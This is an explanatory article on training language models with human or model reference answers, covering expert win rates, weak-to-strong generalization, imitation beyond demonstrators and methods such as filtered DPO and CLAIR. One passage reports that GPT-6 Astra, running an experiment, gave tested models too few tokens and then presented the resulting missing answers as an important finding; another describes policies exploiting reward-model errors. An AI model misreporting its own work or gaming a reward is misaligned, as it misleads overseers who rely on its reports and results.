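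A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human expert and asked other experts how serious the failures were. In nearly half of the ratings, these experts judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. In about 29%, they judged it unfit for use, including 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. A policy that wins most of its comparisons may still give a few terrible answers, like the strong model's 5%, and good references could help remove them.

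### Warning signs during training

Blind comparisons by experts are slow, and each one in GDPval took over an hour. Between comparisons, developers can watch for signs of trouble that are quicker to check.

A model's reward can keep rising while its quality in blind evaluations falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues saw this in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), where they trained a policy against a reward model and let it drift further from the starting model. Human raters liked the summaries better at first and then much less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement.

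At least two faults can produce this pattern. In the first, the policy exploits a reward model's errors. It produces strange answers, and its blind score against the references can fall well below 50%. The developer then needs a better reward model or a larger KL penalty. In the second, a matching objective pulls a strong policy back towards its references. Its score drifts down towards 50%, as the strong model's would from 75%. Its answers also come to resemble the references, and it assigns the references higher probability. The developer then needs better references or a different objective.

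When a judge in adversarial training easily tells the policy's answers from the references, the policy's answers are usually still worse. But if blind raters prefer the policy's answers, the judge may be recognising the policy by its improvements and penalising them. You can't tell these situations apart from the judge's accuracy alone. In the example, the best possible judge identifies the source of an answer 70% of the time for the weak model and 75% for the strong one. Chance-level accuracy doesn't show that the policy's work is as good as the references either, as the grant abstracts with invented findings made clear.

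A later training round that scores worse than an earlier one is another reason to suspect that the model has passed its references, especially with methods such as SPIN that always mark the reference as chosen. It isn't proof, since Cai and colleagues saw accuracy fall over three rounds of DPO on mathematics problems even though the expert's solutions were much more reliable than the model's. Such a decline should prompt a new blind comparison before anyone blames the references.

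### Summaries and translations

Models passed some human references years ago. Stiennon and colleagues worked mainly with Reddit posts, using the short summaries that posters had added as references. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons wrote summaries that raters preferred to these references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. That fits a matching objective, under which even a perfect imitator would be preferred only half the time.

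The trained models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, which made it easier to cover the main points. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a larger, 6.7-billion-parameter trained model about 65% of the time.

The same researchers found that references can be easy to beat. On a dataset of news articles, their raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, so a program could pass its references by copying those sentences, without any skill at summarising.

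*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compares machine translations with the human-written references in FLORES-200, a respected translation dataset. GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, translated 2,009 sentences in each direction between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Two large reference-free metrics then scored both the models' translations and the references. The table gives the share of sentences on which the model's translation scored higher than the reference.

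| | KIWI-XXL metric | XCOMET metric |
|---|---|---|
| Into English, ALMA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English, GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
| Out of English, ALMA | 42% | 35% |
| Out of English, GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that strong models can produce better translations than the gold references, and this seems right for many sentences. But the comparison used no human raters, and the two metrics differ by 25 points on GPT-4's translations into English. They also differ on which model beats the reference more often. This may be partly because the table counts only outright wins, so ties count in the reference's favor. GPT-4's English translations averaged higher than ALMA's on XCOMET (94.7 against 92.7), even though they beat the reference less often.

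The difference between the two directions is probably partly due to how FLORES-200 was made. Its makers started with English sentences and had professionals translate them into the other languages. So when models translate into English, the "reference" is the original sentence, and the models work from a translation of it. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the Chinese text names Haiti's electoral council in full and the English reference has only the abbreviation "CEP". They treat this as an omission in the reference, but the Chinese translator probably added the name. In translation from English, where the reference is a human translation, neither model beat it on more than half of the sentences.

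### Medical answers

Another test is whether the demonstrators can still improve on the model. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, such as facts to include or advice to avoid, and a language model checked each reply against them.

The researchers then asked physicians to write the best replies they could. Physicians who worked without AI help wrote replies that scored lower on the benchmark than the models' replies. A second group started from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models and improved on them. A third group started from replies by the April 2025 models, and their edited versions scored about the same as the originals.

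This design suits a developer who is considering paying experts for new references. If experts can't improve the policy's answers even when they can see them, the references they write from scratch are unlikely to be better. However, a physician who writes briefly will meet fewer of the criteria on a long list, and writing chat replies isn't a normal part of a physician's work. Physicians also wrote the criteria, so the result is consistent with their recognising better answers than they would write.

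### Professional work

GDPval covers longer tasks, averaging about seven hours of expert work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew them from their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human's work, so the references were still ahead.

In later GDPval results, several models win or tie against the human professional in more than 50% of comparisons, and the best does so in roughly 74%. The human's work wins the other 26% or so, which means the best model wins more often than the human unless nearly half of all comparisons are ties. For self-contained office tasks like these, a good professional's work is probably no longer a safe reference for the strongest models.

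On freelance projects, by contrast, AI agents still usually do worse than the human professional, though they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index compares agents' work with what a paid professional delivered on 240 projects, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values these projects at $144,000 in total. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human evaluators judged the work of Anthropic's Fable 5 at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release.

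In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI criticised benchmarks such as GDPval as a guide to when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Then, in October 2026, the group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

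In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

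A second round in November included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's results may slightly understate what models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. If a benchmark drops the tasks that models have mastered, the models will fail most of the remaining tasks.

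These findings are consistent with GDPval's. A model wins a GDPval comparison if its work is better than one professional's, even if both have faults, while Epoch requires work it could use without corrections. GDPval's prompts also explain the task in detail. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. Epoch's tasks require models to work out more of the context themselves.

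The strongest current models often answer short, self-contained prompts better than the stored references, especially if casual writers or older models wrote those references. Professionals' work on long projects with loose instructions is mostly still better than what these models produce. But developers often train much smaller models, and even an old chat dataset may contain better answers than those models give. A developer therefore has to compare the policy it is about to train with the references it would train on.

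## How a model can beat its demonstrators under plain imitation

Researchers have used supervised fine-tuning, with imitation alone, to train models that beat the people or models who wrote their data, even though a perfect imitator would only match its demonstrator. Whether this advantage lasts depends on its source.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a strong version of the pessimistic claim. Suppose several experts answer the same questions, each answer in the dataset comes from an expert chosen at random, and a model with unlimited data fits the result perfectly. The model's probability for each answer is then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. With a single demonstrator, as in the running example, the model's mean quality equals the demonstrator's, which is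 6.9.

The proof assumes that the model samples from its full distribution, that every expert is equally likely to answer any question, and that the fit is perfect. In practice, training and use usually violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Averaging out errors

Developers can sharpen a model's distribution by lowering a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 shift to 0.69 and 0.31, and near zero the model almost always picks the more likely token.

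Low temperature turns the average of the demonstrators' answers into a majority vote. Suppose three demonstrators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A model that has learned how often the demonstrators give each answer is right only 60% of the time at temperature 1. If it always gives the more likely answer, it reaches 64.8%. With 101 such demonstrators, it would reach about 98%.

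The gain disappears if all three demonstrators make the same mistakes, because the majority is then right 60% of the time, the same as each of them. A common misconception can even make the majority less accurate than a single demonstrator. Suppose each demonstrator is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Each still averages 60%, but a majority of three is right 59.4% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 50%.

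Zhang and colleagues tested the vote on chess. They trained three small networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. None was given the rules of chess or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each network over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks both played at around 1500.

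Much of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, sampling at near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. That makes sense if weak players usually make reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in a different way.

The third network did not beat the 1500-rated players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that better players' mistakes vary too little. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who sometimes errs at random, but the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. In positions that came up often enough to measure this, moves did vary less in the datasets that included stronger players. Alternatively, the network may have been too small to play much better than 1500 from move records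 alone, since the other two also stopped around there.

Voting has a more basic limit for a model that is already strong, because the most common answer need not be the best one. In the running example, a copy of the demonstrator sampled at low temperature would always give the reference-grade answer and never the better one, so its mean quality would be 7.0, as under VeriFree's reward. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about chess, writing that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's.

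### Combining what different demonstrators know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect "skill denoising" and describes two other effects, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". The researchers tested all three in an artificial world of facts about fictional people and places. They trained a language model on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each with their own knowledge and mistakes.

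In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew only a fifth of the facts, yet a GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The right answer only had to be more common than any single wrong answer, and the experts' random mistakes were spread over many alternatives.

Skill selection works even at temperature 1, because experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the dataset's answers in their own field, a model that imitates the dataset perfectly is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. If both write equally often about each field, the model scores 70%, as Zhang and colleagues prove it must.

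Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for a model to beat the two experts it imitates. On average over the test questions, the expert more likely to have answered a question must also be better on it. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

The model beats the lawyer and the doctor overall, but it does no better than its reference answers, which are themselves right 82% of the time. In a blind comparison with those answers, it would win about as often as it lost. Selection helps explain how a chatbot can know more law than any doctor and more medicine than any lawyer, but it gives no reason to expect better legal answers than the lawyer's.

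Skill generalization goes further, to questions that none of the experts could answer. If one expert knows who governs a city and another knows where that governor was born, a model trained on both might work out where the city's governor was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts from all the experts, plus 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. On two-step questions that needed facts from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which entities and relations occur together.

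The model knew nearly all the single facts, so it had the knowledge to answer far more than 34% of the questions. When it could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. This turns one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

### Keeping better answers from before

A model may also start fine-tuning with knowledge that its demonstrators lack. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured the result as

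share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor has recovered none of it.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. On predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task closest to alignment, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that the labels need only show the student which task to do, because it learned how to do the task in pre-training. They also point out that the analogy to people supervising a superhuman model is imperfect. Pre-training text contains a great deal of competent human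 work, so the student had already learned from better demonstrators than its supervisor, but a model better than all people would have no such source.

Newer results show that weak labels can help even a student that is already much stronger than the model that produced them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned pre-trained models on answers from much smaller ones. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

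| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | After training on supervisor's answers | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% |

Discarding the supervisor's less reliable answers raised the students to 87.1% and 80.9%.

These gains contrast with the running example, in which supervised fine-tuning makes the strong model worse. This is probably partly because the students had never practised this question format. Temperature may also matter. Suppose a supervisor picks the right option 52.6% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three, at 15.8% each. A student that can identify the right option could copy those frequencies exactly and still rank the right option first every time. It would score 100% when it takes its most likely answer and 53% when it samples.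 If the supervisor instead repeatedly chose the same wrong option, that option could become the student's most likely answer.

Other recent work supports the idea that prior knowledge drives the effect. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment on 471 snapshots of two models, saved at different points in their pre-training. The task was judging which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. Early snapshots did no better than their 1-billion-parameter supervisors, but later ones overtook them and then levelled off. A snapshot's pre-training loss predicted the outcome less well than how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the snapshot's internal activity.

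Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for small two-layer networks. Pre-training narrows the search for the relevant feature to a small set of directions, and the supervisor's labels identify the right one. The number of examples the student needs then depends on the size of that set, however large the full input is. The supervisor's errors still limit how precisely the student can find the feature.

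### Whether an imitator of people can be superhuman

Pre-training a language model is imitation on an enormous scale, and people disagree about how capable it can make the model. One argument is that the model is trained on more text than anyone alive has read, so it can state more facts and use more programming languages than any single author. Another is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A writer can multiply two large primes and print the product before the factors, while a model that predicts the factors has to factor the product. This shows only that the training objective would reward a superhuman skill, which the model may never learn.

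Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, adds that much human expertise is tacit, meaning that people use it in their judgements but cannot state it. A model that predicts those judgements must encode that expertise in some form that others could put to new uses. A model might also detect patterns that people overlook, such as cycles in astronomical records they have kept. Cunningham found little evidence either way at the time, partly because many benchmarks use human labels as the ground truth.

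The main reply is that imitation teaches a model to hide what it knows. The essay *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* describes how a model could guess what sort of person wrote the prompt, activate that person's knowledge, and suppress the rest. Fine-tuning would then move the model from one human profile to another and would not easily produce anything superhuman. Alternatively, the model might have a single, broader store of knowledge and a set of constraints that make each answer sound like a particular person. Developers could then hope to remove the constraints.

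*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the reply more exact by identifying two faults that more data of the same kind can't fix. One is that a model treats its own guesses as evidence. People who name a paper's author have usually looked it up, so when a model guesses "Maxwell" at random, it continues as if the name had been looked up and repeats the error with confidence.

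The other fault is that the model plans as though someone less competent will make its later moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three rounds, in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model is trained on players who choose at random, then asked to play as the winners did. Random players open with a diamond and win 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the time, and they open with a heart and win 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time. Two-thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart. The model opens with a heart equally often, although if it opened with a diamond it would always choose the two further diamonds it needed to win.

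The model still wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67% of its games, compared with 37.5% for the players it learned from. Selecting the winners' behaviour takes the model well past its demonstrators, but imitating that behaviour keeps it short of the 100% it could reach. If the model then learns from its own winning games, its odds of opening with a diamond double each round, and its win rate rises to 75%, 83% and 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit. This retraining goes beyond plain imitation, though, because someone has to record which games the model won.

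The optimists are clearly right about breadth, since skill selection alone produces it. It is less clear how much of that knowledge a model can use on one problem. Abreu and colleagues' model could recall almost every individual fact but still failed two-thirds of the questions that required combining them, which supports the reply. The same model did much better once it wrote out its steps, however, which suggests that the knowledge was hard to use but not inaccessible.

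### What longer training does to these gains

More training can mean more data or more passes over the same data. More data brings the model's probabilities closer to the demonstrators' true frequencies, which makes a low-temperature vote more reliable and leaves skill selection intact. More passes over a dataset with one answer per prompt teach the model to recite each answer, including mistakes that a vote would have removed. The effect of more training on combined skills is harder to predict, because those skills are used on questions the references don't cover.

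The gain from prior knowledge usually shrinks in both cases. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. In their experiments, a student much stronger than its supervisor often became more accurate at first, then less accurate before it had seen all the data once. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues with 2,000 training steps, a well-prepared student quickly overtook its supervisor, then slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's lead is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor. Further imitation reduces that disagreement and therefore the guaranteed lead.

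Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out how the student's error changes during training for a simple kind of network. The student learns each pattern in its supervisor's labels at its own speed ψ, and after training for time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of that pattern. Suppose the truth is one pattern of size 1, which the student learns at speed 1. The supervisor reproduces it at size 0.9 and adds false patterns with a total squared size of 0.09, which the student learns at speed 0.01. The supervisor's squared error is then 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the supervisor's version of the true pattern and 5% of the false ones, and its squared error is about 0.011. At t = 500, it has learned nearly all of both, and its error is back to about 0.10.

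Stopping early can't restore the missing tenth of the true pattern, because the supervisor's labels don't contain it. Oliveira and Paquette show that in their model the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's error, or 0.01 here. This student starts from zero, with no prior knowledge, so early stopping can produce a gain by itself.

A student keeps its lead under a complete fit only if it is unable to copy some of the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a formula for a student that trains only a linear layer on top of fixed features:

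gain = supervisor's error that the student can't represent − student's error when trained on correct labels.

Both terms are average squared errors, and neither depends on how long training lasts. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two scenarios, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger errors. A developer may get some of this protection against copying errors by training only a small part of a network. A large model that trains all its parameters can probably learn most of a smaller model's mistakes if it trains for long enough.

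The strong model in the running example depends mainly on its prior knowledge. A perfect fit to the references followed by a low-temperature vote would leave it at 7.0, well below the 8.05 it started with, so a developer who fine-tunes it on them has to stop early. Agreement with the references is a poor guide to when to stop. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from its supervisor. To find the better stopping point, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the demonstrator, such as blind comparisons of the saved models' answers with the references.

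## Filtering, revising and replacing the references

A developer who can measure quality without relying on the demonstrator can use those measurements both to decide when to stop training and to choose references that are better than what the policy already writes. An objective that pulls the policy towards its references can then improve its answers.

### Dropping references the policy has passed

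The least intrusive repair is to delete a reference once the policy writes a better answer. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, add this step to DPO. They first train a reward model on the preference dataset. Each pass over the data then works as follows:

1. The policy writes one answer to every remaining prompt.
2. The reward model scores this answer and the pair's chosen answer.
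3. If the policy's answer scores higher, the program deletes the pair permanently.
4. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

The rejected answer does not affect the decision. Morimura and colleagues argue that a bad answer marked "chosen" does more harm than a good one marked "rejected". Training makes the model give the bad answer more often and all other answers less often, whereas a model that learns to avoid one good answer can usually give another.

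Suppose the strong model trains on many prompts like the one in the running example, with a perfect reward model. The first pass deletes 57.5% of the pairs, which is the strong model's win rate against the demonstrator. It removes 95% of the poor references and 60% of the reference-grade ones, but none of the better ones. If the policy stays the same between passes, the surviving references average 7.4 after one pass, 7.9 after two and 8.3 after three. The strong model's own average is 8.05, so after three passes a dataset that would have harmed the model has become useful again, though only 15% of the pairs are left.

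The experiments used small models from the Pythia family. The researchers built a preference dataset of mixed quality from the model's own answers to instructions in the AlpacaFarm dataset. A larger reward model selected the preferred answer from two samples for half of the prompts and from 16 for the other half. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with filtering on this mixture did about as well as one trained with plain DPO on best-of-16 answers alone.

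They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. A quarter of the pairs kept their original answers, and the model wrote the answers in the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those the model gave before this training.

| | DPO | Filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

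In a blind comparison, two people preferred filtered DPO's answers to plain DPO's 66% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness. They judged only 50 prompts of each type, so the harmlessness result could be chance. A filtered run took about 2.5 days, compared with 2.8 for plain DPO, because each deletion shortens the later passes.

The main weakness is that the reward model makes the same mistakes on every pass. Suppose it wrongly scores a tenth of the reference-grade answers above anything the policy writes. These overrated answers make up 8% of the references at the start and 35% after three passes, because the filter has deleted most of the others. In Morimura and colleagues' runs, the filter caught a shrinking share of the pairs it should have deleted, which they attribute to fixed errors in the reward model.

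The reward model also has to learn from labels that reflect quality. If the dataset always marks the reference as chosen, as in SPIN, a reward model trained on it will learn to score references above the policy's answers, and the filter will delete very little.

### Lowering the weight on the reference

A developer can also keep every reference but reduce its influence as the policy improves. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, do this in a method called GraphDPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, usually eight, and a verifier scores them. Training then teaches the policy to prefer each answer to all those with lower scores, while answers with equal scores do not compete. A verified reference solution can join the group as an extra answer, with its own term in the loss:

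loss on the policy's own answers + λ · loss on the reference.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, λ falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 over training. The reference therefore has the most influence early on, when few of the policy's own answers are correct. At the end, when λ = 1, the reference still has the same weight as any other answer.

Once a policy has caught up with its references, it probably matters more that the loss compares each reference only with answers the verifier scores lower. A different correct solution from the policy ties with the reference, so the loss does not reduce its probability, whereas SPIN's would. When all eight answers are correct, the reference's term is zero, which happens on about 43% of prompts for a policy that is right 90% of the time.

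Liu and colleagues tested the method on 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. With two answers per prompt, adding the reference raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.8%. With eight, accuracy rose only from 92.4% to 92.8%, which is within the usual variation between runs. The gain with eight answers was larger on the harder MATH-500 problems, from 87.4% to 88.9%. A reference seems to help most when the policy's own samples contain few good answers. These tests compare using a reference with using none, so they do not show how much the falling weight contributes.

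The developer sets the schedule for GraphDPO's weight in advance, so the weight would fall even if the policy had not improved. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (Pshikhachev and Egorov, 2022) instead ties the influence of demonstrations to the policy's progress. The method is for reinforcement learning tasks with rare rewards, and it starts by filling the policy's memory of past attempts with demonstrations. In self-imitation learning, the policy learns from a remembered attempt only to the extent that the attempt's score exceeds the policy's current expected score.

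In the running example, the weak model's expected score is 5.6, so a reference that scores 7 gets a weight of 1.4. The strong model's expected score is 8.05, so the same reference gets no weight, while one that scores 9 gets 0.95. This weighting needs no timetable, but it does need a score for every reference, and stored answers to open-ended questions usually don't have one.

### Relabelling the policy's good answers

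In adversarial training, the judge penalises the strong model's better answers because they are labelled "policy". Leaving the policy's answers unlabelled might fix this. In positive–unlabelled learning, a classifier is trained on examples known to be good and on unlabelled examples, some of which are also good. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, discuss an earlier method of this kind, PU-GAIL, which treats the expert's behaviour as good and the policy's as unlabelled.

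This does not stop the judge from rejecting the better answers, because such a classifier normally assumes that good examples in the unlabeled data resemble the known good ones. Suppose it assumes that 40% of the strong model's answers are good and that these follow the demonstrator's distribution. The judge learns to reject what is left after subtracting them, and 93% of what is left is better answers. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that PU-GAIL does not raise the upper limit on policy performance.

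Wang and colleagues' own method, UID, leaves the demonstrations unlabelled because some may be poor. The policy then tends to learn from the best demonstrations first. UID beat GAIL on simulated robots when the demonstrations were of mixed quality, but Wang and colleagues prove that the policy still ends up copying the demonstrator's whole distribution.

A more effective approach is to relabel answers by their content. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a judge on worked solutions to questions with short final answers. The judge learns from these examples:

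- The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's.
- The negative examples are policy solutions that reach a different answer, and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added.

For arithmetic problems, a program adds the errors by flipping plus and minus signs or changing numbers. For medical questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. The expert's style and the policy's now each appear on both sides, so the judge has to distinguish the sides by something other than style.

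A calculation shows how much this can help when the references are imperfect. Suppose again that 80% of the references are right and the policy is right 95% of the time. Assume that the policy never repeats the expert's mistakes, and that the judge can recognise errors and trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The best possible judge then gives these rewards:

| How the examples are labelled | Right answer | Wrong answer |
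|---|---|---|
| By source | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| By agreement with the expert's final answer | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| By agreement, with one damaged copy of each expert solution | 0.85 | 0.12 |

Labelling by agreement rewards right answers more than wrong ones, and the damaged copies widen that gap because they add many more examples of wrong reasoning.

Experiments by Fanconi and colleagues also suggest that the labels matter a great deal. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 31% of GSM8K problems when the judge was trained without answer agreement, and 56% when it was trained with it. Adding damaged solutions barely changed that accuracy but made the judge better at choosing among the model's answers. Picking the answer the judge ranked highest from several attempts gained 8 points without damaged solutions and up to 18 with them.

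The method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine comparisons, using the best of three reward settings for each model and dataset. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning. That run used a single score at the end of each solution. When the judge scored every token instead, training became unstable and accuracy fell to 38.4%.

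Fanconi and colleagues' method checks whether a solution's final answer agrees with the expert's, which amounts to using the expert's answer as a key, although they describe the method as needing no external verifier. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers directly did better in all nine comparisons, so the judge may be mainly useful for ranking answers and finding errors after training. The method also has the usual problem with answer keys, since it labels a correct solution as negative whenever the expert got the question wrong. If two solutions both agree with the expert, the labels do not favour the better one.

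### Revising the policy's own answer

The repairs so far depend on the original references, but a developer can instead make new ones by improving the policy's own answers. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' version, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), the policy answers a prompt and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more accurate and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen answer, and the policy's answer becomes the rejected one.

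In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was given a table of five restaurants and wrote that two were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo's revision kept the outline of the answer and corrected the number to three. The answers in such a pair differ mainly in ways that matter. On average, an original and its revision shared 43% of their distinct tokens, while an original and an answer GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch shared 24%.

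This difference probably explains much of why, with APO-zero, revisions gave Llama its largest gain on MixEval-Hard while GPT-4 Turbo's own answers made it worse. That 7.65-point gain closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. On a later version of the test with different questions, the best gain from revisions was 5.95 points.

On AlpacaEval 2, though, revisions helped less than pairs in which a judge chose between two of Llama's own answers. Revisions raised the score by 5.1 points with APO-zero, and the judged pairs raised it by 7.6 with APO-down.

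Revising keeps the target better than the policy's answers only while the reviser can still improve them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues revised the answers once, before training, so the policy could overtake the revisions during a long run. A developer could collect and revise new answers after each round, but this stops helping once the reviser can no longer improve them, as happened with the physicians who edited the newer models' replies in HealthBench.

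The reviser doesn't have to write better than the policy. If it raised the strong model's poor answers to reference quality and left the others unchanged, the answers would average 8.20 instead of 8.05. But CLAIR marks every revision as chosen without checking that it is an improvement, so a reviser that damages a good answer creates a wrong label. An independent comparison of each revision with its original would catch some of these cases.

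### Promoting the policy's best answers

When no better writer is available, the policy's own best work can become the reference. *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) does this for simulated robots with a method called self-adaptive imitation learning. It resembles GAIL, with a judge that learns to distinguish stored demonstrations from the learner's past attempts. The simulator scores each attempt when it ends. If an attempt scores higher than the worst stored demonstration, the program adds it to the store, and the judge then treats it as a demonstration.

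Zhu and colleagues explain that a learner should rely on its teacher only while the teacher is better. Adding the learner's best attempts to the demonstrations keeps the teacher better, because the standard rises as the learner improves. The program also has to remove the worst demonstrations as new ones arrive. Otherwise, the worst one would remain and the standard for adding new ones would never rise.

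Suppose the store holds 100 of the demonstrator's answers to the prompt in the running example, and each promoted answer replaces the worst one. If the scoring is free of errors, the strong model fills the store with better answers after about 150 attempts. A matching objective then pulls the strong model towards a mean quality of 9 instead of 6.9. The weak model needs about 1,800 attempts if it doesn't improve along the way, because it gives a better answer only one time in 20.

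Language-model developers already do something similar. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the team sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from an intermediate version of its model and kept only the correct ones. It then used about 600,000 of these as reference answers for another round of supervised fine-tuning.

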